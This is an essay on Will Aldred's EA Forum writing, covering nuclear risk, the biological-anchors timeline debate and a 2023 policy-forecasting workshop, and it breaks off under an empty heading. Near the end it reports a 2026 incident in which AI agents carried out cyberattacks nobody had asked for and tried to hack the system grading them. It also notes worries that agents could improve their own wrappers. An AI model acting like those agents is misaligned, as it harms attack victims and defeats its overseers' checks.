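# Will Aldred's EA Forum writing on AI timelines, AI strategy and moral error

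## Who Will Aldred is and what the writing consists of

Will Aldred is a researcher and online writer who has worked on the risks of nuclear weapons, forecasting the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and AI strategy, meaning what governments, companies and funders should do about advanced AI. Most of his public work is on the EA Forum, which he has also helped moderate. The Forum is the main online discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. His work consists mainly of collections of other people's writing, arguments a few paragraphs long, and comments on other people's posts.

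An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could have had. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Transformative AI (TAI), as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines it, is AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Either could arrive without the other. A company could build an AGI and never release it, and a set of narrower systems could transform the economy without any of them being an AGI. AI timelines are forecasts of when TAI or AGI will arrive, usually given as probabilities by year. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Aldred's later work takes up the separate question of whether those goals are good.

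### Leaving academia

Aldred started out as an academic research assistant, and part of his job was to search Google Scholar for citations that would support his supervisor's papers. He describes this in a December 2022 quick take (the Forum's name for a short, informal post), where he also says he is grateful for two freedoms he found after leaving for research within effective altruism (Aldred, 2022, *Will Aldred's Quick takes*).

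One is the freedom to say why he believes something. In an academic paper, Aldred had to cite an earlier paper for every claim, even if he believed it because he had heard it somewhere else. In EA research, he could write that the last author of a paper had told him. The other is the freedom to think in probabilities. In an EA report, he can estimate that an AI model was made in May 2021, with a 90% confidence interval from March to July, or write that a paper more likely than not contains an important error. In academic papers, as he knew them, he had to argue for a position without conceding anything, and could raise a counterargument only to rebut it.

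This is one assistant's memory of one supervisor's papers, and it is too harsh as a verdict on academia. Many journals accept personal communications as a source, and whole disciplines report confidence intervals. Aldred also describes the second freedom as holding "contradictory beliefs", which makes it sound worse than it is, since someone who gives a claim 70% and its denial 30% hasn't contradicted himself. Still, the complaint explains a good deal about his later work, where the numbers are often personal degrees of belief and the reasons are sometimes conversations. The EA Forum, where he publishes, encourages much the same habits he missed in academia. Its guide to norms asks writers to communicate their uncertainty and the true reasons behind their beliefs.

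### Nuclear risk

In the winter of 2021/22 Aldred was working in community building, the movement's term for recruiting and supporting new members, when he went on a retreat run by people from the rationalist organisations CFAR, MIRI and Lightcone. He recalls leaving badly unsure whether community building did good or harm. He stayed in the job with less energy, and now thinks he should have stopped to investigate, committed himself properly, or found other work. In early 2022 he led discussions on an AI governance course. He later guessed that the reading list provided about 90% of the course's value, and advised people to start reading on their own rather than wait for a place. He added in a footnote that his advice would hold even if the figure were 50%.

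So he already knew the AI governance literature when he took up nuclear risk. That spring he was Nuclear Risk Programme Coordinator at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which ran a summer research fellowship, and his first EA Forum post invited applications to its nuclear stream. Aldred (2022), in *CERI SRF 22 nuclear risk stream*, argues for working on nuclear risk mostly on the grounds that it was neglected. The x-risk community had the equivalent of about 12 people working full-time on nuclear weapons, around two-thirds of them at a single organisation, ALLFED. A junior researcher therefore had a fair chance of producing something useful in one summer.

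Governments and think tanks had worked on nuclear security for decades. Aldred says that, in very broad strokes, they try to prevent nuclear conflict of any kind, while the x-risk community concentrates on the worst conflicts, which could end in extinction or irreversible decline, and on humanity's chances of recovering afterwards. He cites an estimate of around 1% a year for the chance of nuclear conflict, and one of about 0.5% a year for a global nuclear catastrophe from Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Nobody seems to have known how many people should work on the problem. Michael Aird of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, whose thinking shaped much of the post, gave a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 1,000.

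The two men also wrote together. In *Nuclear risk research ideas*, Aird and Aldred (2022) described projects that could help funders decide how much to spend on reducing nuclear risk and what to spend it on, with notes on how to start some of them and who might suit them. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred (2023) quickly surveyed future technologies and warned that their survey was checked less thoroughly than Rethink Priorities' usual work. By July 2022 the summer programme was under way and Aldred was writing quick takes to answer his fellows' questions.

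### From nuclear weapons to AI

In the spring 2022 post, Aldred already argues that some people who want to work on AI governance should do nuclear research first, as training, and flags this as probably the post's most original and controversial part. AI governance was then very hard to enter. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Aldred quotes, thought that a researcher had needed to become one of roughly the top 30 people in the field fairly quickly. The field was also so new that beginners could hardly do work that was useful or even built their skills. Nuclear risk was an older field where it was easier to reach the forefront, and policymakers took it seriously. Someone who had made a name there could later raise other catastrophic risks and get a hearing.

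Aldred's claim only compares a summer of nuclear research with what he thinks most applicants would otherwise do, which is an unrelated internship with some spare-time reading on AI governance. He says that anyone who could get a post in AI governance straight away should take it. He concedes that nuclear work teaches little about AI governance and introduces people to few of those who work in it, gaps that CERI meant to fill with a seminar programme. He also accepts that nuclear risk might not be the best training ground, since cybersecurity, international relations or nearer-term AI policy could serve as well. He was recruiting for a nuclear programme at the time, and he says that he checked himself for motivated reasoning, partly by taking a ready-made list of goals for research projects and noting points for and against under each, so as not to pick only the favourable ones.

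Aldred's evidence is weak for the claim that it is relatively easy to reach the front of the nuclear field. It comes from one person familiar with security policy in Washington, whom he declines to name. An academic supervisor would have struck that out. Aldred thinks a writer should give the real reason for a belief, and he does so here, but readers can't judge how much the informant knew.

His own career then followed the route he had recommended. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, supported both parts of that route with one grant. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $40,250 to Aldred in November 2022 for six months of independent research into nuclear risk and building up his skills in AI strategy. By spring 2023 he was working at Metaculus, an online platform that collects and combines forecasts. There he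 wrote *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), a report on which policies might lower the risk from misaligned AI.

Aldred gives another reason for the move in a comment on how effective altruism chooses its causes. Another writer had worried that the movement might lock in its main causes, and Aldred suggests viewing this as locking out other causes that might matter a great deal. He says the movement attracts people who already care about its established causes, those who work on the most admired causes gain status, and people whose careers depend on a cause have an interest in keeping it a top priority. He offers himself as an example, writing that he left nuclear risk partly because it had become socially difficult, at least in his circle, to be an effective altruist working on it. Conversations kept turning into a defence of why he was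 not working on AI, even outside work and even when he tried to steer away from the subject, and if he defended himself poorly he would look like someone "not getting it".

He calls social pressure "part of the reason", and there is no cause to doubt that he had other reasons too. In July 2022 he had argued in public that nuclear work matters less if TAI is near, and the training argument is older. But good arguments and social pressure both favoured the same move, and he probably couldn't say how much each contributed. When many researchers in one community move to the same problem, outsiders may take it as a sign that the arguments for that problem are strong. If some of them moved because staying put was uncomfortable, the shift is weaker evidence. One person's account can't show how common this was, though Aldred had less reason than most to invent it, since it does him no particular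 credit.

He was still at Metaculus in July 2024, when he announced a week of forecasting questions about the world five years after AGI. He later added a note saying that he left fairly soon afterwards. In June 2025 he was writing on behalf of the EA Forum's moderators, and the Forum's guide lists him as one of five moderators as of 20 August 2025.

The moderators' post of June 2025 is about voting on the Forum, where the guidelines ask people to upvote what is useful and to register agreement separately. Aldred explains that the team was worried because users can vote for the wrong reasons for years without the downvotes and replies that soon alert someone who writes a bad comment. Many people vote and never write, and their votes help decide which posts others see. He ran a poll on how well users knew the guidelines. Two early respondents had guessed correctly what the guidelines said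 but answered at opposite ends of the scale, and he conceded that the poll combined three questions: whether people vote as the guidelines ask, whether they have read them, and whether they remember them.

### Comments, quick takes and collections

Aldred's profile on the Forum shows more than a hundred comments. Many just point to relevant writing by other people, while others make an argument of his own. In one of these, he replies to a post about which values will spread through the universe, according to which civilisations that care most about preventing suffering will lose the race to colonise space to those that want to create as much happiness as possible. Aldred accepts this, but suggests that some of the losers, once they had worked it out, might set off false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything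 it reached. No rival could stop it, so the civilisations most opposed to suffering might win after all, by wiping out themselves and everyone else within reach. He adds that such civilisations might prefer to cooperate, and trigger a collapse only as often as their share of the values in the cosmos would warrant, in which case neither his conclusion nor the post's would hold.

Aldred tries out ideas in quick takes, and the replies often improve them. In January 2024 he proposed an explanation for why vegans and non-vegans in effective altruism talk past each other. If a vegan diet is a small burden for some people and a large one for others, the second group will mostly give up, so long-standing vegans will come largely from the first. Each side will then generalise from its own experience and conclude that the other is lying. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied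 that the public dispute is less symmetrical, because hardly anyone says the diet is a large burden for everybody, whereas some people do say it is a small one for everybody who tries properly. Aldred agreed that his version had missed the difference between personal and universal claims.

Julia Wise, another Forum user, cited survey figures showing that about a third of people who take up a vegetarian or vegan diet drop it within three months, about half within a year, and 84% eventually. With so many people quitting, the filtering Aldred describes could be substantial. But the same survey found that most of those who quit had tried the diet only for their health, while most of those who kept to it had not, so people's motives may affect who stays as much as how hard they find the diet. Aldred's reply to a man who had found the diet hard at first and easy later is less convincing, because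 it counted him among the people for whom the diet is easy. If the outcome decides which group a person belongs to, almost no individual story could be evidence against the theory.

He also changes his mind in public, sometimes quickly. In May 2023 he opposed letting readers put reactions on whole posts, because he thought they might make the Forum look less serious to outsiders who come across research there. Sharang Phadke, who was working on the design, answered that reactions would encourage authors and that the site's seriousness scares some people off posting. By the next day Aldred was leaning towards allowing them, though without the smiley faces.

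The collections are harder to read because the reader has to separate Aldred's views from those of the people whose work he gathers. There are two main ones. The first, from 2022, covers the debate over "biological anchors", a method of forecasting TAI from estimates of how much computation brains perform. The second is a 2024 reading list on the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it should value before doing anything irreversible. Aldred posts on LessWrong as _will_, where he has also published the Metaculus report and three pieces on cooperating with distant civilisations that nobody on Earth could ever contact. In a comment there, he mentions writing the reading list earlier that year and quotes its footnote about recent unpublished discussions of the long reflection. That footnote is Aldred's own testimony, though it appears among summaries of texts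 that anyone can look up.

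## The 2022 collection on biological-anchors timelines

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford the computing power to train a transformative AI. Over the next two years, people wrote many summaries and rebuttals of her method, biological anchors. *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022), posted on 30 July 2022, collects them.

Aldred groups the entries by author, beginning with Cotra herself. He stars the pieces he would read first, chosen mainly because they are short and partly because he thinks they are important. Readers soon suggested additions. Michael Aird sent interviews in which Cotra explains the method more simply, and Jaime Sevilla pointed to a summary by the research group Epoch AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, each suggested a post of their own. In September, Nuño Sempere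 suggested a critique by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. Aldred added all of these and was still adding entries in 2023. He does not say whether he believes the forecast, and the closest he comes to commentary is a tip to begin Kokotajlo's post at the section on why it matters.

### How the forecast works

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors* (2021), Cotra explains that AI would count as TAI if it made economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. In her report, she tries to estimate how much computation it would take to train one model with that effect using the methods of 2020, and when a single project could afford it. She measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

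Cotra bases her main anchors on how much computation the brain does each second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated this at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, partly because the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses that each fire about once a second. Cotra assumes that software will be somewhat less efficient than a brain, and settles on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a human-level model. At about 10 FLOP per parameter (a number adjusted during training), such a model has 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Larger networks need more training data, and Cotra uses the fairly regular pattern in this increase to estimate that training would take about H × 10³⁰ FLOP, as Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

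H is the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for running a company. Nobody knows the right value for TAI, so Cotra uses three ranges and adds three anchors calculated in other ways. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Alexander gives the weights for short and long horizons the other way round.

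| Anchor | What it copies | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, H from 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
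| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, H from 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that every anchor is much too low.

Cotra assumes that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. She also assumes that every two to three years, better algorithms halve the computation needed. In her model, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and budgets then double every two years until they reach 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

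Training a brain-sized network with a horizon of 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), for example, would take 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which would cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, the requirement falls fourfold by 2025, to 2.5 × 10³² FLOP. A $1 billion training run that year buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of about 600,000, or a little over 19 doublings. Cheaper chips provide 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and bigger budgets 0.5, so the gap closes after about 15 years, in 2040, with a training run that costs roughly $170 billion. Cotra's model repeats this calculation for a range of values around every anchor and uses the weights to turn the resulting dates into a probability for each year.

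The model's mix of anchors gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, mainly criticized this "ecumenical" mixing, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Cotra's own estimates at the time were close to the model's, at about 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, according to Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

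By then Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and her median had moved to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported this on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, so the central number in the debate changed within a week of Aldred's collecting it. Her main reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most AI research, rather than do nearly all remote work, since faster AI research would soon produce the remaining abilities. AI research also seemed learnable with short-horizon training. Finally, her original price for computation had been nearly ten times too high, because newer chips were better, large companies got discounts and engineers used more of each chip's capacity.

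### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, thinks that nobody can learn much about when AGI will arrive from biological anchors. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues with an imagined Hans Moravec, the roboticist who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for around 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, then extended a graph of computer speeds until it reached that estimate. Computers reached that speed in 2008, about when the graph predicted, but no AGI followed. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first. Cotra had far more data, but on this view she was still guessing at the other two, and the brain is a poor guide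 to them because it is slow, massively parallel and wasteful.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defends the method as a way of setting limits. Training a brain-sized network by trial and error is the expensive way to build transformative AI, so if a project can afford even that by some date, somebody will probably have succeeded by then, perhaps by a cheaper route nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a limit holds only if the expensive way works at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went far beyond GPT-3, so that objection has failed.

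But anyone who follows Karnofsky in reading Cotra's dates as a soft upper limit should expect TAI sooner than her median, and neither he nor Cotra fully drew that conclusion. Cotra treated the dates as a central estimate because she saw distortions in both directions. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the summary that Aldred starred, thinks her report is more likely to put TAI too late than too early, but he keeps his own dates close to hers because he prefers to err on the late side. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) quotes him as giving TAI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

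Kokotajlo thinks Cotra overestimates how much computation is needed. His "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" considers what people could build with twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more compute than the largest training runs of the time. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP, so this means about 10³⁵. In Karnofsky's summary, Cotra imagines a truly massive amount of computation when much less could easily be enough. If 10³⁵ FLOP is enough, the long-horizon and evolution anchors are far too high, and Cotra should also drop the 10% probability she reserved for even larger requirements. This argument relies on intuition about what people could build, and nobody could test it in 2022, but Cotra still moved partway towards it. Her update gives more weight to short-horizon training and thanks Kokotajlo, among others, for discussions of it.

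Byrnes wrote about the lifetime anchor, which is based on the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, barely more than GPT-3 used. Cotra raised the figure to 10²⁸ and gave the anchor only 5% weight, partly because AI companies should otherwise have been about to stumble on transformative AI already. Google's PaLM passed 10²⁴ in 2022 and was not transformative, which is good evidence that the methods of the time learned less efficiently than a child, but weak evidence about the brain-inspired AI that Byrnes has in mind, since nobody had built that at any scale. For someone who expects AI of that kind, the date depends mostly on when researchers work out the algorithm, which Cotra's curves do little to predict.

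The evolution anchor has received a lot of attention, though it has few defenders and only a tenth of the weight in Cotra's report. Cotra multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ FLOP a second for each, treating every animal as a nematode worm. Karnofsky thinks the result is much too high, because machine learning makes progress far faster than natural selection. It could also be too low, because the calculation leaves out the animals' environment, which might have to be simulated too. Observers also exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so evolution on ours may have been unusually quick. Aldred lists a post by Ege Erdil on this selection effect. Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months on the anchor in 2023 for *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

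The largest attempt to check Cotra's other inputs came from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risks for 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, which moved the median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2090. The spending forecasts made the most difference. The superforecasters' answers implied that the largest training budget would double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's model. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already spent $50 million on GPT-4 in 2022.

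In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar therefore set aside their spending forecasts. Her best guesses gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2050, a little above Cotra's figure. She thought the superforecasters were closer to the truth on algorithms. They expected the computation needed for one image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years, and newer research had found it halving every nine months. A commenter replied that the exercise left out the most important input, the amount of computation TAI needs, and that with a more reasonable view of it Cotra's model gives a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that this input mattered more, but added that for anyone who shares Cotra's view of it, the other inputs still move the date by 40 years.

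### How the forecast has fared

By 2026 there was enough data to check some of this. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander uses John Crox's comparison of the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected effective computation, which is the amount a developer can buy multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. She expected them to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch's figure is 200%.

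Cotra based her estimate mainly on one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

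In the example above, if algorithms improve threefold every year from 2020 and nothing else changes, the 17-minute network becomes affordable in 2030 instead of 2040. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research and originally gave 2043. A median of 2050 can't strictly be wrong yet, and Alexander relies partly on other forecasters' current views to argue that it is no longer plausible. But the growth rates are measurements, and Cotra derived her dates from the rates she used.

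Sensitivity tests might have caught the problem. In a 2022 test, Alexander assumed faster algorithmic progress, a slower fall in chip prices, a lower limit on spending and lower economic growth. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But his changes had largely cancelled each other out, while the real errors were nearly all in the same direction.

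Some critics were more accurate than others. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees none by early 2026. But Yudkowsky also reasoned that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something quicker first, so TAI would come earlier either way. He was right about the direction of the forecast's error. Nostalgebraist called the model little more than an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. That criticism missed the main fault, but Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, also noticed that Cotra had spent little time on prices, algorithms and budgets. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Aldred does not list, predicted faster algorithmic progress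 and objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges.

Kokotajlo's crux matters less than it did. At the pace in the example, needing a thousand times more computation delays TAI by nearly eight years, so people who disagreed by several factors of a thousand had very different timelines. At the growth Epoch measured, the same increase delays TAI by about three years. Alexander also reports that dropping every anchor except the brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes Cotra's result. Many of the posts Aldred collected are about which anchor to believe, but most of the error was not in the choice of anchor.

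People still disagree about what kind of mistake it was. Alexander describes a sound model with one bad number. A commenter in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* replies that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of them simply faster algorithms. A model with that many adjustable parts can produce almost any date, and some critics suspect that it produced 2050 because thirty years was a respectable answer. Yudkowsky had already made this point in 2021, citing an old joke that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. The commenter concedes that he can't demonstrate a social motive. Cotra had written about such pressures herself, noting that a large revision would make her earlier judgement look bad, while her friends and career choices favoured short timelines. The model is flexible, but that is little evidence of conformity,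 because she openly listed the weak points that her critics now quote.

Open Philanthropy's part is harder to excuse. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the conclusions widely because they were not yet the organisation's official view. Yet Karnofsky called her forecast the most informative he knew of for transformative AI, and critics on LessWrong now ask whether the model was a useful step that should never have guided the organisation's decisions. A funder that took Karnofsky's argument about upper limits seriously would have planned for dates earlier than 2050.

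Aldred's collection is now most useful as a record of who said what before anyone could check. Aldred picked the core reading for brevity, and a newcomer who followed the stars marking it would have begun with Karnofsky's summary, which covers algorithms in half a bullet point about "advances in both hardware and software". The critiques by nostalgebraist and Barnett are included, but they are unstarred and near the bottom, under "Others". The collection has nothing on Davidson's revision, Crox's comparison or Alexander's reassessment. A sentence at the top saying that algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed would help today's readers more than another dozen links.

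## Short arguments on AI strategy and priorities

### Nuclear risk and AI timelines

Nine days before he posted the bio anchors collection, Aldred wrote a quick take on why AI timelines matter even to people who don't work on AI. One of his fellows at CERI had asked about his remark that shorter timelines make nuclear risk work less important. He replied that nuclear weapons threaten humanity's survival mainly in the years before TAI, because afterwards we will be "playing a different ball game", and that there are fewer such years if TAI comes sooner. He thinks the same holds for asteroids, engineered pandemics and other risks, so shorter timelines make AI more important and everything else less so.

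He gives the example of a 0.5% chance of nuclear conflict each year. If TAI is 50 years away, the chance of a conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%. If TAI is 15 years away, the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or 7%, so the risk that nuclear work could reduce is about two-thirds smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved to shorter timelines in 2026, and if TAI were five years away, the chance would be 2.5%.

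The arithmetic is right, but it holds the yearly risk constant, and a race to build TAI could raise that risk. Shorter timelines also don't affect all nuclear work equally. Making a war less likely next year prevents the same amount of risk whether TAI is 15 or 50 years away, but work that takes effect late, such as a treaty that takes 20 years to negotiate, loses value.

Aldred could have added that surviving until TAI is worth less if TAI itself is likely to be fatal. In July 2024 he put "p(doom)", the chance of such an outcome, at around 60%, though he thought even more important changes to humanity's course lay ahead if it survived. At 60%, preventing extinction before TAI is worth only 40% of what it would be if TAI were safe, however far away TAI is.

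Michael Aird agreed with nearly all of the quick take but had doubts about the "different ball game" assumption, which he thought was at least 50% likely to be roughly true but nowhere near 99% likely to be almost entirely true. He also reposted a question he had put to Ajeya Cotra in 2021. If TAI arrives in 2050 and the upheaval is over by 2060, could work done now to improve how institutions make decisions still do predictable good after that, apart from any effect on how TAI itself goes? Aird thought it might, because some people campaigned for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the Industrial Revolution, and their work did good afterwards, probably in ways they could have foreseen.

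His doubt makes a large difference to the example. If there is an even chance that nuclear risk continues at the same rate after TAI, then with TAI 15 years away the risk worth counting over 50 years is halfway between 7% and 22%, or about 15%, so nuclear work loses a third of its importance instead of two-thirds. The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, since the Industrial Revolution took generations and left people in charge throughout, while TAI may arrive faster and may not leave people in charge. But Aldred doesn't seem to have held the assumption very strictly. The Metaculus questions he announced about the world five years after AGI included one on whether nuclear deterrence would be undermined, which suggests he thought nuclear weapons might still matter by then.

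### Whether to spend the money now

The day after the nuclear example, Aldred posted what he called a sort-of sequel, about funding for longtermist projects, which aim to improve the far future. Many people he talked to treated this funding as effectively infinite and thought that only good projects were scarce. Such optimism was common at the time. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had made its founder, a backer of effective altruism, very rich. *EA and the current funding situation* describes the movement's growth as unusual but not a freak event, and expects its funds to be considerably larger in future.

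Aldred answered with a list of things that could plausibly absorb all the money at once. It includes genetic sequencing and surveillance to catch new diseases, protective equipment, spending on AI policy, making or buying advanced chips, and backing whichever lab the movement would most like to reach TAI first. He says he spent about three minutes on the list, and he doesn't recommend funding anything on it. His view was closer to holding most of the money back for "crunch time", when it could shape TAI, or until the right strategy was clearer.

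Aird asked whether Aldred meant that the movement could spend everything on projects that look at least slightly good in expectation, meaning that their likely benefits outweigh their likely harms, or only that it could spend everything on projects that might turn out to be good, although some currently look harmful. If only the second, weaker claim is true, the people Aldred was correcting are largely right, because the movement still lacks good projects. Aird added that even the weaker claim is a reason not to waste money on barely useful projects, since some of the big uncertain ones may later prove worth funding. He thought that spending more than $1 billion in 2023 on each of the AI items would probably mean funding some things that do harm in expectation.

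The chips and the favoured lab are the obvious candidates, since both could speed up the race. Aldred's wish to wait for strategic clarity also fits the weaker claim better than the stronger one. The title of his quick take, "We could spend all longtermist EA money, now", overstates his argument.

FTX collapsed that November, which ended any idea of infinite money, though for a reason unrelated to Aldred's list. The collapse also showed that a donor who plans to give later may have nothing left to give. A fund that waits for crunch time also can't hire researchers whose training needed to start five years earlier. And if employees of AI companies eventually donate shares they can't sell yet, a dollar is a larger part of total funding now than it will be later.

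Someone then has to recognise crunch time when it comes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, a funder who took Aldred's advice in 2022 should be spending heavily by now.

### The workshop forecasts

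Aldred's longest piece on strategy, published on 16 May 2023, contains mostly other people's judgements. It describes a two-day workshop held that spring by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 people took part, some of them professional forecasters and the others experts on AI or AI policy.

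The organisers began with four possible worlds in 2030. In one, society has stopped AI development not far beyond GPT-4. In another, an international body controls the only superintelligent system. In a third, people hand more and more decisions to competing companies' AI systems until, around 2028, life starts to get worse and hardly anyone understands why. In the last, a company secretly uses AI to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030. The experts named developments that would push the world towards each of these worlds, and the organisers turned the most important into forecasting questions. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the published figures are the median answers. Aldred warns readers not to treat them as authoritative.

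| Forecast from May 2023 | Median | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for AI, by 2027 | 15% | None in force |
| Required reporting of large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | In force from late 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Firmware that tracks how chips are used, by 2028 | 7% | Congress is considering location tracking only |
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4, by 2027 | 45% | Meta released one, Llama 3.1, in July 2024 |
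| Joint commitment by three of the largest labs to hold back AI, before 2027 | 50% | Four leaders separately endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 |
| US–China treaty on openness about large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | No treaty, but steps towards a hotline for AI incidents |

The reporting forecast was the most pessimistic in hindsight. Five months after the workshop report, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. Whether the order would have counted depends on the question's exact terms, but few participants seem to have expected even that much so soon.

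They also doubted that prominent people would come out against racing, and gave Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a 25% chance each of doing so by 2025. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 both men endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours of its publication, as did Elon Musk. These separate posts would not by themselves meet the workshop's test of a joint commitment.

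Participants repeatedly said that governments would act after a "warning shot". They put the chance of US limits on computing by 2025 at 10% without a moderate AI catastrophe and 30% with one. They thought such a catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030, but a disaster counted as moderate if it led a single senior official in one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Something like a warning shot came in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei gives this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House to keep the House in session. So the alarm produced political pressure, but no computing limits have followed yet.

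#### Which policy would help most

Workshop participants were most hopeful about rules on APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model. That spring, programmers had begun building "wrappers" such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model plan and act by itself. Participants feared that these agents might keep improving their own wrappers. They put the chance of this at 90% without a rule against models calling their own APIs, and at 67% with one. Adding "export controls", which would make it illegal for Americans to open-source models above a certain level of power, lowered their estimate to 60%.

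The export controls may account for much of the reduction in risk that appears to come from the API rule. Participants gave the API rule a 7% chance of passing by 2027 and the two policies together a 5% chance, so the export controls are also in force in most of the futures behind the 67% figure. Taking all the numbers literally, the API rule alone would leave the risk at about 84%, and most of the benefit would come from adding the export controls. Medians from five or six people can't support that much arithmetic, which is a good reason not to rank policies by them.

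A deeper problem with drawing policy advice from such forecasts is that the two kinds of future they compare differ in more than the policy. A country that has passed strict AI rules has probably had a scare first, which may also have made its companies more careful. In any case, developers took the opposite course, and by 2026 the worry was about swarms of agents.

#### Checking the firmware forecast

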